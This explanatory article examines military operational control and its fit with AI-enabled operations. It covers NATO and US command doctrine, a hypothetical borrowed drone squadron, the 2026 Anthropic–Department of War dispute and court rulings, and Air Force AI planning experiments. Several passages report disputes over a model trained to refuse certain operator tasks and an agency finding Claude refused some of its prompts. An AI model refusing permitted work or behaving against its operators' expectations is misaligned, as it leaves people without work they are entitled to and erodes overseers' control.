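# Operational control in military doctrine and its use as a standard for AI-enabled operations

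## Command, control and the five functions

Operational control is the control a military headquarters exercises over an operation. It consists of five functions: planning, direction, prioritisation, synchronisation and deconfliction. A headquarters uses them to decide which targets its forces attack, when and with what, and to keep those forces from interfering with one another. For most of military history, officers did all of this work. Software now does a growing part of it, sometimes using artificial intelligence (AI). Military doctrine sets out how to judge whether a commander has an operation under control, but it is disputed whether that standard also fits operations that run partly on AI.

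### Doctrine, orders and law

Doctrine is the body of official principles that guide how an armed force acts. Most of it is drawn from experience in wars and exercises. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Basic Doctrine* (2003) calls doctrine "authoritative, but not directive", which means that commanders must know and weigh it but may depart from it when the situation requires. The same publication estimates that doctrine can often supply 70, 80 or even 90 per cent of a solution. The figure is not based on measurement, but it roughly indicates how much the service meant to leave to judgement.

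Rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when, where and how they may use force, leave commanders less discretion. NATO's main publication on running operations is *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), known as AJP-3. Under AJP-3, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing political body, authorises the rules, and a commander who finds them inadequate has to request a change through the chain of command.

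The law of armed conflict takes precedence over both, and three of its rules govern attacks. Distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to cancel the attack if it proves unlawful.

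A headquarters that breaks one of these three rules has acted unlawfully, whereas ignoring doctrine may only be poor practice and is occasionally the right decision. Doctrine can therefore serve as a standard of competent practice that a force has set for itself, but it cannot be used to decide whether an attack was lawful.

### Levels of war, commanders and staffs

Military writers divide war into three levels. At the strategic level, governments and their most senior commanders set the aims of a war and provide the means. At the operational level, commanders plan and run campaigns and major operations in a theatre so that the fighting achieves those aims. At the tactical level, units fight battles and engagements. In the 2011 edition of its basic doctrine, the U.S. Air Force distinguished the levels by their questions: why and with what a country fights at the strategic level; what to affect,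 by which courses of action, in what order and for how long at the operational level; and how to fight at the tactical level. A mission's level depends on the result the planners want, so the same aircraft with the same bomb can fly a tactical or a strategic mission.

The five functions matter most at the operational level. Several tactical commands may need the same scarce reconnaissance aircraft or long-range missiles, so NATO often keeps such assets under control at this level, where a commander can allot them as needed. The headquarters is usually joint, meaning it runs forces from at least two services. In a NATO operation, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe commands at the strategic level. A joint task force commander at the next level down runs the operation, and component commanders lead the land, sea, air and special operations forces.

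A staff prepares the joint commander's decisions and turns them into orders. Staff officers work in numbered directorates, such as J2 for intelligence, J3 for current operations and J5 for plans. A fixed cycle of meetings and reports, called the battle rhythm, coordinates their work. A typical day starts with a briefing that covers the past 24 hours and the next 24 in detail, and the following 48 in outline. The commander's main meeting is the joint coordination board, which issues priorities to the components and settles conflicts between them. Smaller boards and working groups supply it with analysis, draft plans and target lists. Much of this work involves handling text, maps and schedules under time pressure, which partly explains why headquarters have been quick to adopt software.

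### Command belongs to a person, control to many hands

NATO defines command as the authority vested in a member of the armed forces to direct, coordinate and control military forces. AJP-3 describes it as "an intrinsically deliberate, human activity" that carries personal responsibility and accountability. A commander's authority is partly legal and partly earned through credibility and evident competence. A machine cannot hold command under this definition, but NATO stipulates this without arguing for it.

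Control is a commander's authority over the activities of other organisations, including the responsibility for carrying out orders. It is narrower than command because it covers only part of those activities, but wider because the organisations may lie outside the commander's own chain. Commanders use it to keep an operation moving in the intended direction and to change course in time. Civilian agencies do not take orders from military commanders, so a commander may only be able to coordinate and deconflict with them.

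AJP-3 adds that a staff often executes control under the commander's guidelines, so hundreds of people share the work under one person's authority. NATO commanders may delegate authority but always retain responsibility. The U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* (2007) is stricter, allowing a commander to delegate command to another commander but never to a staff.

The Air Force illustrated this with a quarrel from the Pacific war. On 4 August 1942 Major General George Kenney took over the air forces under General Douglas MacArthur. The same day MacArthur's chief of staff, Richard Sutherland, sent Kenney orders that fixed take-off times, weapons and even tactics. Kenney answered that these decisions belonged to the air commander, and proposed that they go next door and ask MacArthur who was supposed to run the air force. Sutherland withdrew the orders. The account is Kenney's own and favors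 him, but the principle does not depend on the details. Sutherland was closer to MacArthur than anyone, yet he had only the authority MacArthur gave him. By the same reasoning, software that takes over staff work would have no authority of its own, however good its output.

The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026), a paper from an American air-power research institute, makes a similar division, drawing on Marine Corps doctrine. It treats command as the human function of deciding, and control as something that supports command without replacing judgement. Control is also inherently imperfect, because it helps people coordinate but cannot guarantee that they comply, and the Marines expect communications to fail in war. A standard for AI that required complete control would therefore exceed what any human headquarters has achieved.

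### Two meanings of "operational control"

In NATO and American usage, "operational control" (OPCON) has a formal meaning that differs from the one given at the start. It is one of several degrees of authority that a commander can receive. A commander with OPCON may direct assigned forces for specific missions, usually limited by function, time or place. OPCON does not cover administration or logistics.

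The grant of authority and the work of control can each exist without the other. A commander may hold OPCON over a squadron and lose all working control of it when the radios fail. A headquarters with little formal authority over a neighbouring force may still fit that force's movements into its own plan through liaison officers and goodwill. It is therefore convenient to use "OPCON" for the grant and "operational control", written out, for the work.

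The Air Force has defined control both as authority and as the work of directing operations. In 2007 it called control the process and system by which commanders plan and guide operations, and printed next to this a joint definition that makes control a kind of authority. The U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025) treats control as authority. Under this usage, the crew of a radar aircraft who steer fighters towards a target are doing battle management, though most people would say that they control the fighters. The stricter usage makes it easier to see who is responsible for a decision, but it leaves no convenient term for whether an operation is going where its commander wants, which is where AI has most of its effect. New software in a headquarters can change a good deal about how the work gets done and how much of it the commander understands without changing who holds OPCON.

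### The five functions and where they come from

Suppose a joint force wants to stop an armoured column from crossing a river. Planning is working out how to reach the objective and choosing between courses of action, such as destroying the bridge or holding the far bank. Direction is telling subordinates what to achieve and within which limits, and correcting course as events unfold. The order might be to make the bridge impassable by dawn without hitting the dam upstream. Prioritisation is deciding which tasks or targets get scarce time, space and resources first. If only four aircraft can carry the right bomb, the bridge goes ahead of a fuel depot. Synchronisation is arranging activities in time and space so that they support one another, such as starting to jam enemy radar shortly before the aircraft arrive. Deconfliction is keeping apart activities that could interfere with or endanger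 one another, such as the bombers' flight and friendly artillery fire across their path.

The list goes back to American air doctrine and its principle of "centralized control and decentralized execution". Under this principle, one airman should control the air power in a theatre, while lower commanders decide how to carry out each mission. In 1997 the U.S. Air Force defended the principle with historical examples. It argued that competing commanders had divided American air power early in the Second World War and throughout the war in Vietnam, with poor results. In the Gulf War of 1991, a single central plan governed 2,000 to 3,000 sorties a day, and more than 500 flight leaders and other subordinates executed it. The Air Force's statement of the principle did not yet break control down into parts.

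By 2003 the U.S. Air Force had defined centralised control by six functions: planning, direction, prioritisation, synchronisation, integration and deconfliction. It repeated this list in 2007, but the 2011 edition instead required the air commander to direct, integrate, prioritise, plan, coordinate and assess. The new list added assessment and dropped synchronisation and deconfliction as separate items, presumably because coordination covered them. The same edition rejected a proposal to speak only of "centralized planning and direction", on the grounds that those two words leave out much of what control involves.

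In a 2021 rewrite of its basic doctrine, the U.S. Air Force replaced the principle of centralised control with "centralized command, distributed control", because it expected to fight enemies who could cut off or destroy a central headquarters. A 2025 Air Force publication describes centralised command as the responsibility and authority for planning, directing and coordinating, but states that control through one central air operations centre remains the preferred method for now. NATO's air doctrine still prefers centralised control with decentralised execution, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary, *AJP 3.3 bite size doctrine*.

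AJP-3 contains all five ideas but does not present them as a set. NATO's definition of command and control includes direction, and planning has its own publication. The rest appear in an annex on managing the "engagement space", the part of the environment in which forces plan and conduct their activities. The annex lists coordination, synchronisation and prioritisation. It treats deconfliction as part of coordination, which it describes as uniting activities that help one another and deconflicting those that might clash. It puts prioritisation last because coordination and synchronisation reveal competing demands, and somebody then has to choose between them.

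Neither AJP-3 nor the Air Force's current account of centralised command lists exactly these five functions. They are the six functions of 2003 without integration, which means fitting different capabilities into one effort. Integration overlaps so much with synchronisation that a separate test for it would be hard to devise. Anyone who holds an AI system to these five functions is combining older air doctrine with current joint doctrine, and cannot claim that any force has promised to meet that exact list. The individual functions are better supported, since each appears in current NATO doctrine.

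Different headquarters can also hold different functions, and a bad division can get people killed. The Air Force's example is Linebacker II, the bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong in December 1972. Planners on Guam had worked out tactics for B-52 bombers over North Vietnam, but when the campaign opened, Strategic Air Command in Nebraska took over mission planning. For three nights it sent the bombers in along the same line, at the same height and with the same turn after release, which slowed them over the thickest missile defences. After heavy losses on the third night, planning went back to Guam, while Nebraska kept control of the targets. Later raids came from several directions at once, and the overall loss rate fell well below that of the opening nights. Nobody lacked authority during the first three nights, but the planners knew too little about the place they were planning for, a failure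 that would not be visible on a chart of command relationships.

### Three kinds of military AI

AI is used in command and control in at least three forms. A decision-support system gathers or analyses information, or ranks or recommends options, and leaves the formal decision to a person. It might compare satellite images, flag a vehicle as a likely missile launcher and propose a weapon to use against it. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. One example is a loitering munition that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it, without an operator confirming the target. Diplomats have focused mostly on autonomous weapons, often in terms of meaningful human control, a standard proposed in 2013.

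The third form is the AI agent that carries out staff work. An agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that completes a task in several steps, such as searching databases, running other software, drafting documents and acting on the results. In a headquarters, an agent could read the night's reports, identify two missions that need the same tanker aircraft, redraw the schedule and send it to the units. If an officer must approve the new schedule, the agent works much like a decision-support system. But even an agent that fires no weapon performs some prioritisation and direction if its schedule goes out unread.

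The categories describe uses more than products, since the same image-recognition model can rank targets for an analyst or guide a munition in its last seconds. The categories also affect the five functions at different points. With an autonomous weapon, people do most of the planning and deconfliction before launch, and the weapon then chooses among targets in the search area. Decision-support systems and agents are used earlier, in staff work, where they can shape all five functions before anyone has picked a weapon.

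## Operational control as a delegated authority

Every military AI system is operated by people in some unit, and a commander needs the authority to employ that unit. In a coalition, this authority is often operational control (OPCON), which lets commanders use a force that is not their own. The terms on which OPCON is granted determine who may deploy, reassign or split up the borrowed unit. These terms long predate software that a company can replace from one month to the next, and they fit such software imperfectly.

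### What OPCON includes

NATO's agreed definition describes OPCON as an authority granted to a commander, so someone else must have held it first. The grant is usually limited by function, time and place. For example, an ally might lend a NATO commander an engineer battalion to repair bridges in one province until the spring. If the commander wanted the engineers to guard a prison or stay for the summer, he or she would have to go back to whoever granted the authority.

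Within those limits, the commander may deploy the battalion from one bridge to the next, and may keep tactical control or assign it to a local brigade. But the definition excludes the separate employment of a unit's components, so the commander may not send the battalion's divers to a port while the rest of the battalion stays at the river. OPCON also excludes administration and logistics, so the lending country remains responsible for pay, discipline and spare parts unless a separate agreement transfers some of those responsibilities.

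### Wider and narrower grants

NATO's AJP-3 distinguishes the degrees of authority by how far the holder may reorganise the force, assign it missions, delegate authority over it, coordinate its movement and protection, and plan and coordinate its work. The four main degrees apply to the engineer battalion roughly as follows.

| Degree | What the holder may do with the battalion | Typical holder |
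|---|---|---|
| Full command | Everything, including discipline, promotion and supply | The battalion's own country |
| Operational command | Give it new missions, reassign it or split it | Supreme Allied Commander Europe |
| OPCON | Direct it, as a whole unit, for the agreed missions | A task force or component commander |
| Tactical control | Direct its movements in detail for a task already set | A local commander |

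Full command exists only within a country's own forces, so no NATO commander has it over another country's troops. AJP-3 calls the difference between operational command and OPCON very distinct. Under operational command, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe can use a force anywhere in the assigned area of operations. Under OPCON, the commander can use it only within the strategic plan that the North Atlantic Council has approved, and must keep the force's structure intact unless the parties agree otherwise. The structure is protected because a unit's supply arrangements may not survive a split, and a multinational contribution may consist of parts that cannot work without each other.

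Australian joint doctrine defines OPCON in nearly the same words as NATO and differs mainly in the higher degrees of command authority. It adds a degree called theatre command, which the Chief of the Defence Force gives to the officer who prepares and runs joint operations.

*Understanding OPCON* (Berry, 2010) describes the American scheme under the joint doctrine of the time. Federal law gives combatant command only to combatant commanders, such as the head of U.S. Central Command, and doctrine bars them from transferring or delegating it. Operational control (OPCON) is a subset of combatant command and is defined by doctrine, not law. It includes organising and employing forces, assigning tasks, designating objectives and giving the direction a mission requires. Tactical control is narrower still, covering the use of a force within a mission already assigned. Only the President or the Secretary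 of Defense can move forces, and OPCON over them, from one combatant command to another, as happened when Marines from Pacific Command rotated through Iraq and Afghanistan.

American OPCON therefore looks wider than NATO's and in places closer to NATO's operational command. An American officer who receives OPCON over an allied unit on NATO terms could easily assume more authority than the ally has given.

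### May a commander break up a borrowed force?

American officers disagree about whether the US version of OPCON lets a commander break up an attached unit. According to Berry, joint commanders did so routinely and many officers believed the doctrine allowed it, but Berry thought they had misread it. The doctrine excludes from OPCON authoritative direction over logistics, administration, discipline, "internal organization" and unit training. It does not define internal organisation, but the other items all concern the attached unit's own affairs, so Berry concluded that the term refers to how that unit arranges its own parts.

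Officers who take the opposite view rely on OPCON's powers to prescribe the chain of command and organise subordinate forces, both "within the command". Berry took "the command" to mean the joint force as a whole. A commander with three Army brigades and a Marine expeditionary unit may place the Marines under the tactical control of one brigade, which leaves three units to supervise instead of four and keeps the Marine unit whole. Berry rejected the argument that commanders may go further because doctrine does not specifically prohibit it, on the grounds that they have only the authority that a directive, a superior or a law specifies.

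That answer is persuasive, since a system of delegated authority makes little sense without it. The rest of the case is less clear, because Berry had to infer from scattered passages that the power to reorganise an attached unit belongs to combatant command, and conceded that clearer language would be useful. NATO's definition avoids most of this dispute because it explicitly excludes the separate employment of components.

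### Transfer, delegation and national caveats

Member states own most of the forces that NATO commands and lend them on conditions. NATO uses "transfer" for moving authority from one chain of command to another, and "delegation" for passing it down within one chain. A country transfers authority over a unit to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, normally when the unit arrives in the area of operations. The Supreme Allied Commander then delegates authority to a task force commander, who may delegate some of it further.

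No one in the chain of command can delegate more authority than they hold. If a country has transferred only OPCON to the Supreme Allied Commander, the Supreme Allied Commander cannot give the task force commander operational command. A commander who delegates authority may later change the conditions or take the authority back before the mission is over. The subordinate answers to that commander for carrying out the task.

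Countries also attach caveats, which are national restrictions on how others may use their forces. A government might forbid its aircraft to fly at night, or keep its infantry out of a particular district. Caveats apply in addition to the rules of engagement, and the receiving commander has to know about them before planning because no one in the NATO chain can waive them. Lent personnel always remain under the full command of their own country, which often keeps a national chain of command alongside NATO's. Their commander may therefore answer to two superiors, one of them in the national capital.

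### A borrowed drone squadron

Suppose a country lends a NATO task force a squadron of twelve armed drones. Software on board recognises armoured vehicles and proposes them as targets to an operator, who decides whether to fire. The country transfers OPCON for six months so that the squadron can find and attack armoured vehicles anywhere in the task force's area, with the caveat that it may not attack inside towns. The Supreme Allied Commander delegates OPCON to the task force commander, who gives tactical control to the air component commander.

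The task force commander may move the squadron to another airfield in the area, but AJP-3 lets countries keep some influence over movement within and between theatres, and the squadron may depend on national transport. The air component commander directs the individual flights.

Splitting the squadron requires the country's agreement. Without it, the task force commander may not send six drones to support the army and keep the other six, or lend the squadron's image analysts to another headquarters. This rule has some value for a unit that uses AI, because if the analysts are the people who notice when the software misidentifies a vehicle, a detachment without them would be a different and more dangerous unit.

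The commander may order the squadron to attack a different armoured column each night, because the country lent it for that purpose. Hunting for radar stations would be a new function and would need the country's consent. Even the Supreme Allied Commander cannot order an attack in a town, having never received the authority to do so. The country may withdraw the squadron early, because it transferred authority conditionally and never gave up full command. Its allies have no authority to keep the drones, even if they resent the withdrawal. The task force commander can also stop using the drones at any time.

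It is harder to say who has authority to retrain the model. After the first snow, the software might start to mistake tractors for armoured vehicles, and the task force might want to retrain it on local winter images. If retraining is maintenance, it is the lending country's responsibility. If it counts as training, NATO doctrine supports either answer, because NATO expects countries to send trained and equipped forces but its task force headquarters directs training in the theatre. American doctrine excludes unit training from OPCON. An officer could also argue that changing what the software recognises as a target is part of directing the squadron, which is the purpose of OPCON.

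The country has the best claim, because retraining alters its equipment in a way that lasts after the squadron has gone home. But the country could then install a new model in the middle of the campaign and change which vehicles the squadron reports, without taking back any of the authority it had transferred. The task force commander would hold the same OPCON over a unit that behaved differently. The definition of OPCON does not require any safeguard against this, but the parties could name the model version in the terms of transfer and require notice, and perhaps a fresh trial, before any replacement.

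### When a company supplies the model

The lending country may not have built the model either. A company that trained the model, licenses it and delivers new versions has no military authority, but it can still limit what the squadron does, by contract or through the model itself.

Suppose the licence forbids attacks without an operator's approval, and the task force commander wants the drones to attack on their own when their radio links fail. The licence does not reduce the commander's OPCON. If the order is lawful and the country has no caveat against it, the squadron can carry it out, though the country may then be liable for breach of contract. If the company has instead trained the model to refuse, the order is still valid, but the software may not carry it out, so the commander keeps OPCON but loses some operational control. The commander can read a contract before planning, but may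 not discover a trained refusal until someone tests for it or an operation depends on it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 such limits led to a public break between the U.S. Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. U.S. defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed Claude Gov to be used for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those terms in place, the department gave the company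 a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the department asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

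Both sides then argued in public about who makes military decisions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the department, not private companies, makes them. Anthropic complained that the latest contract language made "virtually no progress" on its two exceptions (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (quoted in Common Dreams). On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions.

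In the drone example's terms, Anthropic's two exceptions resemble national caveats, since they exclude certain functions and leave the rest to the user. But a government that imposes a caveat has full command of the force and answers for it, while Anthropic commands no forces. The department could therefore reasonably object to restrictions that went beyond the law and came from outside the chain of command. It also had the ordinary remedy of buying from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch.

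The accusation of a veto rested partly on a meeting on 4 December 2025. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, declared that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. He described this as an "approval role" in the chain of operational decisions. A supplier that could refuse a request during an operation would have more power than the holder of NATO's coordinating authority, a weak degree of authority that allows its holder to require others to consult but not to compel them to agree. However, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Anthropic was offering to make exceptions to that policy, which would have loosened the limits, though a commander who needed an exception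 would still have had to wait for the company's answer.

Michael also cited an unnamed Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the work, the legality of the use or something else. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

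### What the courts decided

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for the company on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic's public criticism, denied it due process and gone beyond the first statute, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

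The evidence in that case matters more for operational control than the constitutional ruling. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department deployed it. The company also could not see the department's prompts or enforce its usage policy by technical means. A deployed model does not change by itself. Updating it means replacing it with a newly trained model, which cloud providers and the department test before approving it for operations. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. The government later dropped this argument and relied instead on the risk that the company might deliver a subverted new version.

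The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit heard the challenge under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 8 April, during the war with Iran, it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) includes the order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the department obtains AI during an active conflict.

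On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, held that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. The statute covers technology that someone may "manipulate" to affect its function, and the majority held that training a model to refuse tasks counts, even when the motives are good. According to the court, as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the two rulings can stand together because this statute applies to "any person" and requires no hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing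 that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

The two courts described Anthropic's power over Claude quite differently, but many of their findings are compatible. A company may be unable to change the copy a headquarters is running but still decide how the next version behaves. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The main risk for a commander therefore comes when a new version arrives, and the main safeguard is the department's own testing. Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why such testing would fail to find hidden biases. The government also conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other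 "black box" model, so changing suppliers would not remove the technical problem.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, telling the court that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). By early December the full court had not announced a decision, and the Pentagon could continue to exclude Claude from its systems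 and from contractors' work for it.

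## Planning and direction

A commander who has received forces must decide what to do with them (planning) and tell them to do it (direction). In practice the two overlap, because commanders issue instructions before the plan is finished and keep revising it after the fighting starts. Both functions narrow the choices left to subordinates. By the time a pilot receives a target, planners and commanders several levels up have ruled out most of the ways the force could have used violence that day.

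### NATO's planning sequence

Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (AJP-5, 2026), planning starts with political guidance. Political leaders ask the Supreme Allied Commander Europe to assess a crisis and develop military options, normally together with non-military ones. The joint commander may advise on those options but has no other chance to influence strategic planning. Once the political leaders choose an option, a planning group in the joint commander's headquarters works through seven steps.

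| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | A directive or warning order from the higher commander | Initial guidance to the staff and warning orders to subordinates | The joint commander, within the directive |
| Mission analysis | The directive, intelligence and the initial guidance | A restated mission, an outline design and the commander's initial intent | The joint commander, who validates the analysis |
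| Developing courses of action | The mission, the design and the commander's selection criteria | A few workable options | The planning group tests them, and the commander picks which to develop |
| Analysing them | The options and the enemy's possible responses | Refined options, with tasks and forces for each | The planning group, with subordinate headquarters |
| Comparing them | The refined options and the wargame results | A ranking and a recommendation | The planning group, which only recommends |
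| Decision | The recommendation and the commander's own assessment | One course of action, a refined intent and a planning directive | The joint commander |
| Plan development | The chosen course of action | A concept of operations, then an operation plan | The joint commander, then the higher commander |

When an armoured column is driving towards a river, the planning group first works out how much time it has. Headquarters that plan one after another should each use no more than a third of the time remaining, so that subordinates can make their own plans. If the column will reach the river in 72 hours, the joint headquarters gets up to 24 hours and the air component gets up to 16 of the remaining 48, which leaves at least 32 hours for the squadrons.

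Mission analysis establishes what the force has to achieve and what limits it. Planners deduce what the facts imply and use those deductions to decide what action is needed. In NATO's example, the available seaports can handle only limited traffic. Planners deduce that large, heavy forces cannot arrive quickly, and conclude that the commander should send people ahead to enlarge the ports and find alternatives. Where facts are missing, planners may make an assumption if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. They may not assume away a serious problem, such as the enemy's air defences. The staff also needs a branch plan, which is an alternative prepared in case an assumption proves false.

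The analysis also identifies outcomes to avoid, which can restrict force long before anyone picks a target. In one NATO example, the enemy's army must not lose more than half its armour and artillery, because greater losses would destabilise the region after the war. Planners include such limits in the rules of engagement. In the river example, such a limit could forbid destroying the whole column, even though every tank in it is a lawful target.

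The group then develops courses of action, starting with the enemy's. It identifies the one the enemy is most likely to take and the one that would be most dangerous. Its own options might be to destroy the bridge, to hold the far bank, or to let the leading tanks across and cut them off. Each option has to pass five tests:

- Feasibility: the force has the time, space and resources to do it.
- Acceptability: the likely gains are worth the expected costs, including casualties, collateral effects and harm to society.
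- Completeness and compliance: the option covers who does what, when, where and why, and follows allied doctrine.
- Exclusivity: it differs enough from the other options to give the commander a real choice.
- Suitability: it accomplishes the mission within the commander's guidance.

The staff must repair or reject an option that fails, and may not present it to the commander as it stands. This saves the commander's time but gives the staff considerable power, because they may wrongly judge an option infeasible and drop it before the commander sees it. The commander can partly correct for this when reviewing the tentative options, by adding, removing or changing them.

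Officers then wargame the options, playing out the action, the enemy's reaction and the counter-action. Ideally they test every option against both the most likely and the most dangerous enemy course of action. If the force destroys the bridge, the officer playing the enemy might send the column to a ford 20 kilometres north, and the staff would discover that nobody is watching the ford. A wargame exposes risks and opportunities, but NATO warns that it neither validates nor invalidates an option. Its results depend on the participants and their assumptions.

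The planning group compares the surviving options against the criteria the commander set earlier. It recommends the one most likely to succeed with acceptable losses and within the risk the commander is willing to accept. The commander can accept the recommendation, change it, combine it with another option or ask the staff for a new one. NATO expects the commander to explain the choice, including the risks accepted, which leaves a record of who accepted them.

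The staff turns the decision into a concept of operations, a short statement of what the force will do and in what order, and then into a much more detailed operation plan. The higher commander must approve the concept before the staff can finish the plan. Along with the concept, the staff produces a list of the forces needed, a request for rules of engagement and a proposal for categories of target. The officers who later draw up target lists start from these categories, so if the proposal covers bridges and air defences but not power stations, their lists start without power stations.

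### How a commander directs the force

An operation plan becomes an order when the commander puts it into effect. The central part of the order is the commander's intent, a short statement of what the force should achieve and why. NATO's *AJP-3* requires the intent to include a clear statement on protecting the civilian population. In the river example, the intent might be to keep the column on the east bank until Friday so that reinforcements can reach the capital, and to leave the dam intact.

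Subordinates need to know the reason for a task because plans go wrong. Suppose an air commander is ordered to destroy a bridge to stop the enemy from crossing a river, but the enemy blows up the bridge and brings up pontoons. A commander who knew only the task would have nothing left to do, but one who knew its purpose could attack the pontoons without waiting for new orders. Mission command, NATO's philosophy of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how, depends on their knowing the purpose. If the commander's intent is badly written, subordinates will confidently pursue the wrong goal.

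The staff drafts the rules of engagement alongside the plan. It makes provisional requests during mission analysis and submits a formal request with the concept. The North Atlantic Council decides on these requests when it approves the operation plan. If the Council refuses a permission the plan depends on, the staff has to change the plan. The rules do not limit the right of self-defence, but countries interpret that right differently. Some do not allow deadly force to protect property, so a commander may need troops from another country to guard a fuel depot.

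Commanders also keep certain decisions for themselves. NATO asks them to identify these in advance and to leave subordinates the latitude they need for everything else. For example, the joint commander might retain the decision on any strike within two kilometres of the dam. The air commander could then order an attack on the bridge but would have to ask before hitting a tank parked below the dam, even if the rules of engagement allowed the strike. Asking lets the more senior officer weigh the risk of a flood, but it takes time, and commanders who retain too many decisions will lose fleeting targets.

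Once the operation is under way, the staff assesses whether units are carrying out the plan and whether the plan is working. Units can carry out a plan that fails, for example by bombing a bridge as ordered while the enemy column crosses at a ford. A working group presents proposed changes to the commander at an assessment board.

Planners prepare some corrections in advance by identifying decision points, the moments when they expect the commander to have to choose. A decision support matrix lists the information that should trigger each choice. In NATO's example, the staff recommends that the commander move supplies to another base when certain conditions hold, including a high threat of ground attack against the present base, an alternative base that is ready to receive the forces, and local troops available to guard it. This format resembles an if-then rule in a computer program, and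 software could easily monitor the conditions. But the matrix only prompts the decision, and the commander still has to make it.

### The Nellis experiments

NATO's new planning doctrine covers AI only briefly. An annex on future planning says planners should consider where and how much to use AI and machine learning in decisions, and should integrate AI support for targeting. It does not explain how a planning group should check the output. AJP-3 warns more generally that commanders and planners need to understand the biases their tools may introduce.

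American projects have gone further. In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded Thunderforge to a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. The project is meant to draft operation plans and orders and to wargame courses of action automatically. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes it as one of the clearest examples of language models entering the decision phase of command and control.

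The best-known performance figures come from the U.S. Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of short experiments run in 2025 by a unit at Nellis Air Force Base. In DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. The U.S. Air Force rated the software, after two weeks of development, about as accurate as human planners. A general told reporters that the software was about 400 times faster than the staff, but Breaking Defense (2025) noted that some of the software's plans would not have worked.

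In DASH 3, six industry teams and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators in a simulated battle. The software generated courses of action in under a minute, taking account of risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, while human planners typically took around 19 minutes. Of the best tool's solutions, 97 per cent were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human planners' options. These figures come from the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, which was issued by the public affairs office of the wing that took part.

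This comparison is between the best machine and typical people. Henley gives no viability figure for the other tools, and does not explain who judged the plans, how many they judged or whether they knew which plans came from software. According to War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, the standard was essentially whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces. That is close to NATO's feasibility test. A plan can pass such a test and still cause more civilian deaths than the commander would accept.

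The company behind the 97 per cent had also standardised the data, cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written material before using its software on the problem, War on the Rocks reported. In a real headquarters, someone would have to do that work during the operation, with contradictory reports. The simulation did not fully include weather, and referees announced closed airfields and delays manually. The organisers watched for hallucinations, the false or irrelevant outputs that language models sometimes produce, and the team saw none.

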